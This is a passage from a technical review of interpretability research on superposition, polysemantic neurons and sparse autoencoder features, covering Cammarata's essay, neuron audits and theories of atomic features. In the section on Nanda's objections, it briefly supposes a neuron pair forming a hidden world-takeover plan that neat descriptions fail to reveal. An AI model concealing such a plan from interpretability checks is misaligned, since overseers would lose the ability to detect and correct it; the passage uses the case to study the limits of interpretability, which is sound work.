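The readings are right for any single feature and for any two neighbours. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, neither fires, and feature 2 fires even though it is absent. The same thing happens with all pairs that aren't neighbours, which make up five of the ten pairs.

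Adjusting the bias can't fix this. The reading for feature 2 is 0.618 here, where the feature is absent, but only 0.191 when it is present together with feature 4, so any threshold low enough to detect it in the second case would also give a false positive in the first.

"Feature 2 is present" is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for feature 2 to fire, but it may still be a very good description of when it fires. If each feature is present independently with the same probability, and always at full strength, its precision and recall are as follows.

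| Probability that each feature is present | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Once features are rare, halving their frequency roughly halves both kinds of error. There is also an exact condition. Feature 2 fires if and only if

x₂ + 0.309(x₁ + x₃) − 0.809(x₄ + x₅) > 0.309

This is short and has no exceptions, but it is a statement about five concepts instead of one.

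How much information the network loses depends on whether features can vary in strength. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along feature 2. If feature 2 can have a strength of 0.618, it produces the same point alone as features 1 and 3 do together at full strength, and later layers can't distinguish the two cases. If every feature is either absent or at full strength, the vector's length distinguishes them. The 32 possible combinations then produce 31 different points, because only "all five" and "none" coincide. Nearly all the information is still there, but a weighted sum with a threshold can't extract it.

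Gurnee and colleagues draw a similar contrast between graded and all-or-nothing features. With graded features, a small value of the true feature can look like a large value of an interfering one. Elhage and colleagues, whose features are graded, found that networks rarely stored more than five in two dimensions. A study of memorised items, which are all-or-nothing, found that networks could store many more. But those items also never occur together, so grading may not explain the whole difference.

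### Thousands of dimensions

Real networks have many more than two dimensions to work with. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. We can show this by choosing directions at random, setting each coordinate to +1 or −1 and scaling the result to length 1. The overlap between two such directions is the average of d random signs, which is typically about 1/√d in size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on such averages, the probability that the overlap lies outside the range from −c to c is at most 2exp(−dc²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is no larger than exp(dc²/4), the expected number of pairs outside the range is below 1, and some choice of N directions must have no such pairs.

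With c at 0.1, this guarantees about 268,000 directions in 5,000 dimensions and 72 billion in 10,000. Doubling the dimensions squares the number.

Small overlaps add up, so a network can't necessarily use 72 billion features. The typical overlap between random directions in 10,000 dimensions is 0.01. If 100 other features are active and all of them push an absent feature's reading upwards, they add 1 to it, as much as if the feature were present. If some push up and others down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1.

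Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove results for both situations in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. They treat each feature as either present or absent and ask when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the features present.

A suitable bias exists for every combination of up to k features if and only if, for each feature, a total calculated from its overlaps with other features is less than the squared length of its direction. The total is the sum of the feature's k largest positive overlaps, which give its highest possible reading when it is absent, and the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, which give the most its reading can fall when it is present. In the pentagon, the total for k = 1 is 0.309, which is below 1. For k = 2 it is 0.309 + 0.309 + 0.809 = 1.427, so the pentagon fails as soon as two features can be present together. Three features at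 120° to each other pass for k = 2, because their only overlaps are −0.5 and the total is therefore 0.5. For large sets of well-spread directions, the largest k that passes is around √d.

Their main theorem for random inputs allows many more active features. Suppose each of the n features is present independently with probability p. The bias for feature i places the threshold halfway between the readings for "absent" and "present", after allowing for the average interference:

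bᵢ = −½‖wᵢ‖² − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢ·wⱼ

Then with a probability of at least 1 − ε, all n features are read correctly at once, provided that

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) × (α/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6)

Here α is the smallest squared length of any direction, μ is the size of the largest overlap, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In the proof, the interference left after subtracting its average is a sum of independent random terms, which is rarely large enough to cross the threshold. The logarithm comes from requiring the interference to stay too small to cross the threshold for all n features at once.

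If the directions have length 1, are spread evenly and overlap little, ‖W‖² equals n/d, and the average number of active features can be on the order of d/log n. The constants in the formula are conservative. For 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions with a 1% chance of error, it allows about 58 active features, even if the overlaps are as small as possible.

Under these conditions, "the feature is present" exactly describes when the feature fires, on nearly every input, even though the layer has far more features than neurons, so superposition alone doesn't rule out definitions. However, the theorem applies to well-chosen directions and independent features, and the features of real text are neither equally common nor independent.

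### Recovering more than a threshold can

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, offers more powerful ways to read features than a weighted sum and a threshold. Klindt and colleagues explain that when at most K of N features are active, M dimensions are enough to recover them with high probability if M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). For a million features with 100 active, K log(N/K) is about 920.

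Sparsity is essential here, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate why with colours. They place red, green and blue at 120° to each other in a plane. A dark red (red at one third intensity, no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon (red at full intensity, green and blue at two thirds each). If a colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, the salmon is excluded and every point corresponds to one colour.

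The same mathematics also limits how many features a network can store and recover. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features means more are active at once. The number the network can recover is therefore at most proportional to its number of dimensions, m. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is m/(p log(1/p)), or about 145 features per dimension when p = 0.001.

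Fully recovering the concepts requires knowing their directions and then searching for the sparse combination that reproduces the activations. An SAE's encoder has only one layer of weighted sums and thresholds, so it doesn't do this search, and Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such encoders fall short of the best possible recovery. An SAE feature can therefore have poor precision and recall even when the activations determine exactly which concepts are present. But the network's next layer usually begins with weighted sums too, so information that only a search can extract may be of little immediate use to it.

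### Interference and vagueness

If interference causes an error, the error depends on which other features are active. This could explain why features, including the Arabic one, are less precise when they fire weakly. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 neurons. Many neurons had a large weight on one main feature and small weights on others, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature and their weaker ones from a mixture. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that weak activations in language models have the same cause.

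Interference can also create exceptions. In one of these networks, a neuron stored two features unequally, so the first interfered with the second much more than the reverse. Another neuron suppressed the second feature's output when the first would have triggered it falsely. This prevents false alarms, but the network may miss the second feature when both are present. The best description of when the second feature fires would need an "unless" clause about an unrelated concept.

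Gaps of this kind can also arise without superposition. Chanin and colleagues found them in SAE features for artificial data where the directions did not overlap, and the sparsity penalty alone produced them.

Superposition can't explain vagueness either. The toy model takes the feature values x as given. If it has a dimension for every feature, WᵀW can be the identity matrix, so x̂ = x and interference disappears. But if the value of "furniture" for a picture of bookends is 0.5, it will still be 0.5 after perfect recovery.

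The concepts best suited to superposition are in fact those with the sharpest edges. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the phrase "social security". A neuron can detect it by checking for "social" followed by "security", which leaves a wide gap between its activations when the phrase is present and when it is absent. The phrase also can't occupy the same position as another phrase, such as "prime factors", so the two never interfere by being present together. Whether a text is in French may depend on many small pieces of evidence, and a network may treat it as a matter of degree. Small amounts of interference are then harder to distinguish from weak evidence. (How far superposition accounts for the polysemantic neurons in real language models is a separate and disputed question.)

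One way to distinguish interference from vagueness is to show the network a concept with as little else as possible, as Cammarata and colleagues did with drawings of plain curves. This should remove most of the interference from clocks and other objects. Their curve detector still gave graded responses, so at least some of the grading probably reflects how well a shape matches the curve it responds to most strongly.

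## Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In*. They considered whether it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share, but rejected the idea because images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies. They also described a car detector that passes its signal to several neurons in the next layer, most of which detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores "car" across the dog neurons for later layers to use.

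These examples helped persuade many researchers to describe the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his co-authors had misread both examples. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, many neurons that seemed to require a list of unrelated things to describe may have much shorter descriptions.

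### The V shape

Cammarata had seen the images that activate neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what single feature they might share. Within seconds he saw that it was a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the front end of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and foxes' faces to the list of activating images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

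The neuron fires on the pool table and the train, which are neither cat faces nor car fronts, and this counts against "cat face or car front" as a description. "V shape" covers them, so it has better precision. These cases don't show whether the neuron fires for every V, such as a printed letter or an open pair of scissors. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. If a cat's face activates the neuron but a bare V at the same angle doesn't, a V shape is necessary but not sufficient. Drawings of plain Vs would settle this, as drawings of plain curves did for the curve detectors.

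A common property that somebody notices afterwards may also be illusory, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns even in the top sentences for random directions. Still, the V shape is not a complete surprise, because the appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already noted that when neurons in layer 4e react to several concepts, the concepts usually look alike.

In the car and dog example, Cammarata says that no later neuron takes the combination as input, so the network can't be using it to store "car". He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

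### Hidden properties and offshoots

The essay explains apparent mixtures in two quite different ways, and only one of them makes a definition likely.

Inputs that seem unrelated sometimes share a property that nobody had spotted. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the case of a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words. If this holds for all the neuron's strong activations, "a 'pr' word, in any language or encoding" is a short description with high precision.

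Cammarata thinks the cause is more often what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". "Diy" contains "iy" and means "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". This is a family resemblance of the kind Wittgenstein described.

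"Iy, diy or do it yourself" exactly describes what this neuron fires on so far, but it doesn't predict whether the neuron will fire on other phrases. "Home improvement" is about as close to "do it yourself" as "do it yourself" is to "diy", and the only way to find out whether the neuron fires on it is to try. Knowing how the neuron developed explains why these inputs belong together, but not which other inputs it fires on.

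Superposition would instead group things because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. A smaller network should then pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and didn't find this. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars.

Those versions include later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With network size and training data unchanged, these improvements raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They had come to respond to neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

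This is good evidence that the messy late layers of InceptionV1 had a more ordinary cause than superposition. It is weaker evidence about language models, because overlap helped the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues when features were rare, and text contains very many rare names and phrases.

### Counting neurons with one job

For language models, the essay relies on audits. The main one covers Qwen3-32B, whose neurons multiply two weighted sums:

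activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The first factor, SiLU(g·x), works as a gate. If g·x is 3, the gate's value is 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −3, the gate's value is only −0.14, and the activation is close to zero in both cases. Such a neuron can therefore have large positive or large negative activations. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

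He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles is reasonable because later layers can tell a positive activation from a negative one, but it makes the share with one main job higher than counting whole neurons would. If 10% of poles have more than one job or an unknown one, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole.

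The estimates also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He opposes using one threshold for all neurons. When he looked closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of what he saw was not an arbitrary mixture.

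Mistakes in the tools can also make the count too high. One tool listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the text before each activation. In many of those cases, the next word was "boat".

A further audit examined GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons GPT-4 had tried to explain in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, whereas the 2023 project counted 1.7% of the model's neurons as interpretable. Sampling error is only about four percentage points, and the difference in standards matters far more. In 2023, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations, and a neuron with one main meaning and a dozen offshoots could easily fail that test but pass the new one. thezvi makes the same complaint about the popular comparison of 1.7% with 90%, which also involves two different models.

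### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata can count the "iy" neuron as having one job with offshoots, while a stricter judge could count two or three jobs, even if they agree on every activation. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted more than two meanings per neuron on average. Cammarata accepts that the number depends on what one views as one thing (for example, whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice), but he doubts that it matters much for interpretability. He cares more about why things share a neuron. That may be the right priority for his purposes, but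 anyone who wants a definition needs to know whether it has one condition or five.

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that a neuron has several meanings because they are similar from the network's point of view. This hypothesis is also hard to refute if the standard for similarity is loose. If sharing a neuron were enough to show that two things are similar, no mixture could count against it, so similarity has to be measured in some other way.

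Nanda also objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times report, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The descriptions "pointed objects" and "socks" could both have perfect precision and recall without revealing the plan. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. That should help expose wrong descriptions, but it doesn't ensure that the descriptions are complete.

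### Modes, and how well descriptions predict

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a more definite criterion in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token through only a few of many groups of neurons. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drive its activation and which later ones use its output. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes", so two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

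Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The paper is also more guarded than the essay and says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. Even here, someone could argue that the tornado mode is an offshoot, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado".

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on the neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is impressive, but it leaves the neuron's recall, the share of passages fitting the description on which it fires, almost completely open. Suppose the test used equal numbers of both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires on 100 of every 10,000 passages of ordinary text.

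| Where the judge's errors fall | Passages that fit the description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on passages where the neuron fires | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All on random passages | 1,090 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the description wrongly matches 990 of the 9,900 passages that don't activate the neuron. Random text is also an easy test because it seldom contains near misses, such as a passage about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

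Other results from the same paper are harder to achieve with a vague description. A model given only a neuron's description could simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible simulation of them could. Agents could also write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly. Tigges and colleagues note that the stronger an activation is, the more precisely they can describe it.

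### One vector, several subjects

A neuron may fire on unrelated inputs and still do the same thing each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the list of numbers that the layers pass along, so only the size and sign of its contribution change from one input to another.

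One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An existing automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the John neuron does that and still counts as contributing one concept. The result is also at least partly compatible with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread. That paper treats neurons as polysemantic because each one contributes to several features of the computation, depending on context. The John neuron's push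 towards "John" can likewise help to name a hacking tool in one passage and an evangelist in another.

The output also suggests a better description of the input. "The next word is probably John" is short, covers both passages and, like the rule for Arabic script, is easy to check by computer. But it is probably not sufficient.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so other neurons probably supply "John" in some of the places where this one is inactive.

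*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from the view that many neurons mix concepts, and tries to separate them using only the weights. The method compares a neuron's weights with every token in the vocabulary and calculates the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few scores stand far out from the rest. Neurons for a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, so the method rotates a neuron's weights to find directions that also have high kurtosis. But kurtosis measures how few tokens stand out, so somebody still has to judge whether those tokens are related. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 1,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve, whether the ten tokens are all names of towns or five towns and five spices.

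### How many neurons a behaviour needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, the sets of components that produce a given behaviour. They found that circuits are as sparse in neurons as in SAE features, so a behaviour doesn't involve far more neurons than features. They used the neurons' own activations instead of the output of the whole block, in which the next table of weights has already mixed the neurons together. Their result removes one argument for preferring SAE features, though a neuron can belong to a small circuit without having a short description.

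Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity by keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token and setting the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. If weak activations matter this little, a description of only the strong ones may be good enough for many purposes.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original figure had also left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model in the companion paper keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

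According to the same post, neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. An exact definition of when such a neuron fires would have to include the router's condition for sending it a token as well as the neuron's own.

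### What would decide between the readings

Cammarata could be right about nearly every neuron even if most of them have no definition. A central meaning with offshoots is easy to understand, and people use words like "game" this way every day. But a definition in the form of a short necessary and sufficient condition requires either a property that all the inputs share or a rule for how far the offshoots extend.

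Researchers could find out how often each case occurs by writing a description from half of a pole's activations and testing it on the other half and on near misses. They would measure precision and recall at several thresholds and record how both change as the description gets longer.

| Reading | As the description gets longer | After retraining from another seed |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden property ("pr") | One short clause already fits well | The same property often gets a neuron |
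| Offshoots ("iy", "diy", "do it yourself") | Each related clause improves the fit | Similar groups recur, with different edges |
| Superposition | Each unrelated clause improves the fit | The groups are mostly different |

The last column follows from Cammarata's account of superposition, in which a network could have packed its concepts in many almost equally good ways. To avoid circular judgments of what is "related", raters could compare pairs of clauses from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, without knowing which pairs were which.

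The choice of inputs would affect whether a neuron appears to mix concepts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to both Goodfire pieces by returning to the original purpose of this research, which includes anticipating what models will do in situations unlike their training data. A neuron may appear to respond to one concept on ordinary text and have an offshoot that only unusual prompts activate. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, and its result will depend on which passages the labellers see and how weak an activation they count.

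## Is there one right set of features to define?

A trained network has a fixed set of neurons but no known fixed set of features. The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend on its dictionary size, its sparsity setting and the random numbers used to start training. A sharp definition of one of these features may therefore describe the researchers' choices as much as the network.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set leaves nothing out, and in an atomic set no feature is a combination of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues argue that an SAE won't find such a set however large it is, though some researchers had hoped that a large enough one would.

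### Splitting and merging

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount an example from Bricken and colleagues, whose base64 feature became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues define splitting as occurring when the narrow features hardly overlap and together fire on roughly the same inputs as the broad one. This kind of splitting does little harm to definitions, because the broad feature's definition is the narrow ones joined by "or". Both dictionaries can be right at different levels of detail.

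Larger dictionaries subdivide features, but they also add ones that smaller dictionaries miss. Leask and colleagues took individual features from an SAE with 1,536 units, trained on GPT-2 small, and added them to one with 768 units. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error fell when the new feature supplied missing information and rose when it duplicated something already represented. The features that helped were mostly those whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). There were 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was far from complete.

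Much larger dictionaries are probably incomplete too. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE with 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The language model also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, so Olah guesses that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found.

Features can also merge as a dictionary grows. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although that dictionary contains no new information.

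Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the units that made up a feature, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

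This is good evidence that many directions aren't atomic, but it doesn't provide definitions. The list of parts would fit any famous German physicist whose name begins with E, while the original feature might fire only on Einstein. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained, which may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

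### The same data, another seed

Even with the size fixed, two training runs can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

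Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42%. Training seven more SAEs on Pythia helped only a little, because about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.87 at telling passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, where the average score was 0.72. The feature's nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so a feature can have a good description and still be missing from another run.

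How much the seed matters also depends on the type of SAE. The figures above are for Top-K SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 had reported over 90%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Stability alone doesn't show that a feature is right, because two runs of the same tool share its assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, found in experiments on synthetic data that SAEs miss concepts whose arrangement doesn't match their design's assumptions.

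### Features of a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features fire. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. As a control, they replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise at each occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance.

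In the control, the structure seems to come from the input text. A random network receives the same input vector every time a given word appears, and its layers largely preserve the differences between words, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Such a feature may have a perfect definition ("the token is 'nature'"), but the definition describes the text and not anything the network has learned.

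Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each SAE feature responds to. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, whereas in random networks they mostly responded to only one token or a few. This suggests that the features of trained networks are not equally shallow. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger for small models. Still, a high score alone is not good evidence of a learned concept, and running the same test on a random network is an easy safeguard.

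### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that networks could have one right set of features even though SAEs disagree. Their theory starts from a single postulate about the representation f(x) of an input x:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here z(x) is a list of M feature values, none negative and at most K of them nonzero. Each column of A is a direction of length 1, and f(x) is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions of f(x).

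The postulate also requires the directions to be distinct enough that for some fixed γ > 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

This ensures that the representation determines the features. If two lists z and z′ gave the same representation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and A(z − z′) would be zero. By the inequality, z − z′ would then be zero, so the two lists would be identical. The pentagon of five features in a plane fails this condition for K = 2, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same point as feature 2 alone at a lower strength.

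The first theorem compares A and z with any other dictionary that also reproduces every representation exactly. It assumes that the features are "rich", meaning that any K of them can occur together, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional flat spaces contains all the combinations. Under this assumption, any other dictionary must use at least K features on some input, and one with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K on some input. A dictionary with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic, and they have verified their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

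In the blue square example, the richness condition holds if blueness and squareness vary separately in strength. A single "blue square" direction then reproduces only the inputs where the two are in one fixed proportion, so the dictionary of nine combinations fails and "blue" and "square" are the atoms. If each is always either absent or at full strength, the richness condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The nine combinations then work perfectly, with one feature per input instead of two. So whether there is a unique set of features can depend on whether the features vary in strength.

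The theorem is best read as an ideal case. Real text can't be fully rich, since some features exclude others and some imply others (anything about potatoes is about food). The theorem also allows alternative feature sets with more than M directions, as long as they use at least K features per input.

The second theorem, the recovery principle, explains how imperfect SAEs could still find atoms. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms outside the m most common. Under conditions on how the atoms occur, a dictionary of size m with the right K and a nearly optimal error contains a close match for every atom with

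pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. Two SAEs could therefore agree about common atoms while dividing up the rare ones differently.

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree elsewhere would require a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". "Tree" and "sidewalk" cover all the cases with no more words, so there is an incentive to use those instead.

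The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, m. Ignoring constants, that is 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more.

### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts.

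The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. For SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions had a match in all five larger sizes in Google's gemini-embedding-2, and 69.4% did in the other model. The next table gives the figures for gemini-embedding-2 and the share of features that match when only the seed changes.

| Features in the SAE | Matched under another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
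|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models, and Peng and colleagues compared only the decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass. Both studies found less agreement between larger dictionaries. The features that persist tend to be common, as the theory predicts.

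The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different data will share the atoms common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of training datasets, such as one built from Wikipedia and one from other sources. For principal component analysis, an older method that picks the directions of greatest variation, the share of matching directions was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

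The third concerns broad and narrow features. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with only one feature will learn a mixture that fires on all pets. A dictionary with two does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither feature fires on all pets. A dictionary with three can have one for each atom, so it again has a feature that fires on all pets.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern with the first letters of words. For each dictionary size, the table gives the recall of the best feature for words starting with "a" on four groups of those words.

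| Features in the SAE | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

"Starts with a" describes a feature well in the smallest and largest dictionaries, but in the middle one it has large exceptions, like those that feature absorption produces. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many features per input as the largest, the description no longer fit the middle dictionary worse than the others. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from too tight a sparsity limit. This is encouraging for definitions, because some exceptions then come from a setting that researchers can change.

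Larger dictionaries can also replace a long definition with several short ones. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE has separate features for these.

The tests support the theory, but it would have been hard for the theory to fail them, because the theorems don't give a value for C and so don't predict whether 70% or 20% of features should persist. A stronger test would predict that share in advance from how common the features are.

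### What the theory leaves out

The theory doesn't guarantee that an atom can be described in words. An atom belongs to the most economical dictionary for a network's representations, and people may have no name for what it tracks. Peng and colleagues find it remarkable that so many SAE features make sense to humans. They suggest that human minds also use sparse representations, which pushes them toward the same concepts. As indirect evidence, they found about 11,000 matching features, or about 8% of each dictionary, in the largest SAEs for their two models, including one for a group of plants called milkvetches.

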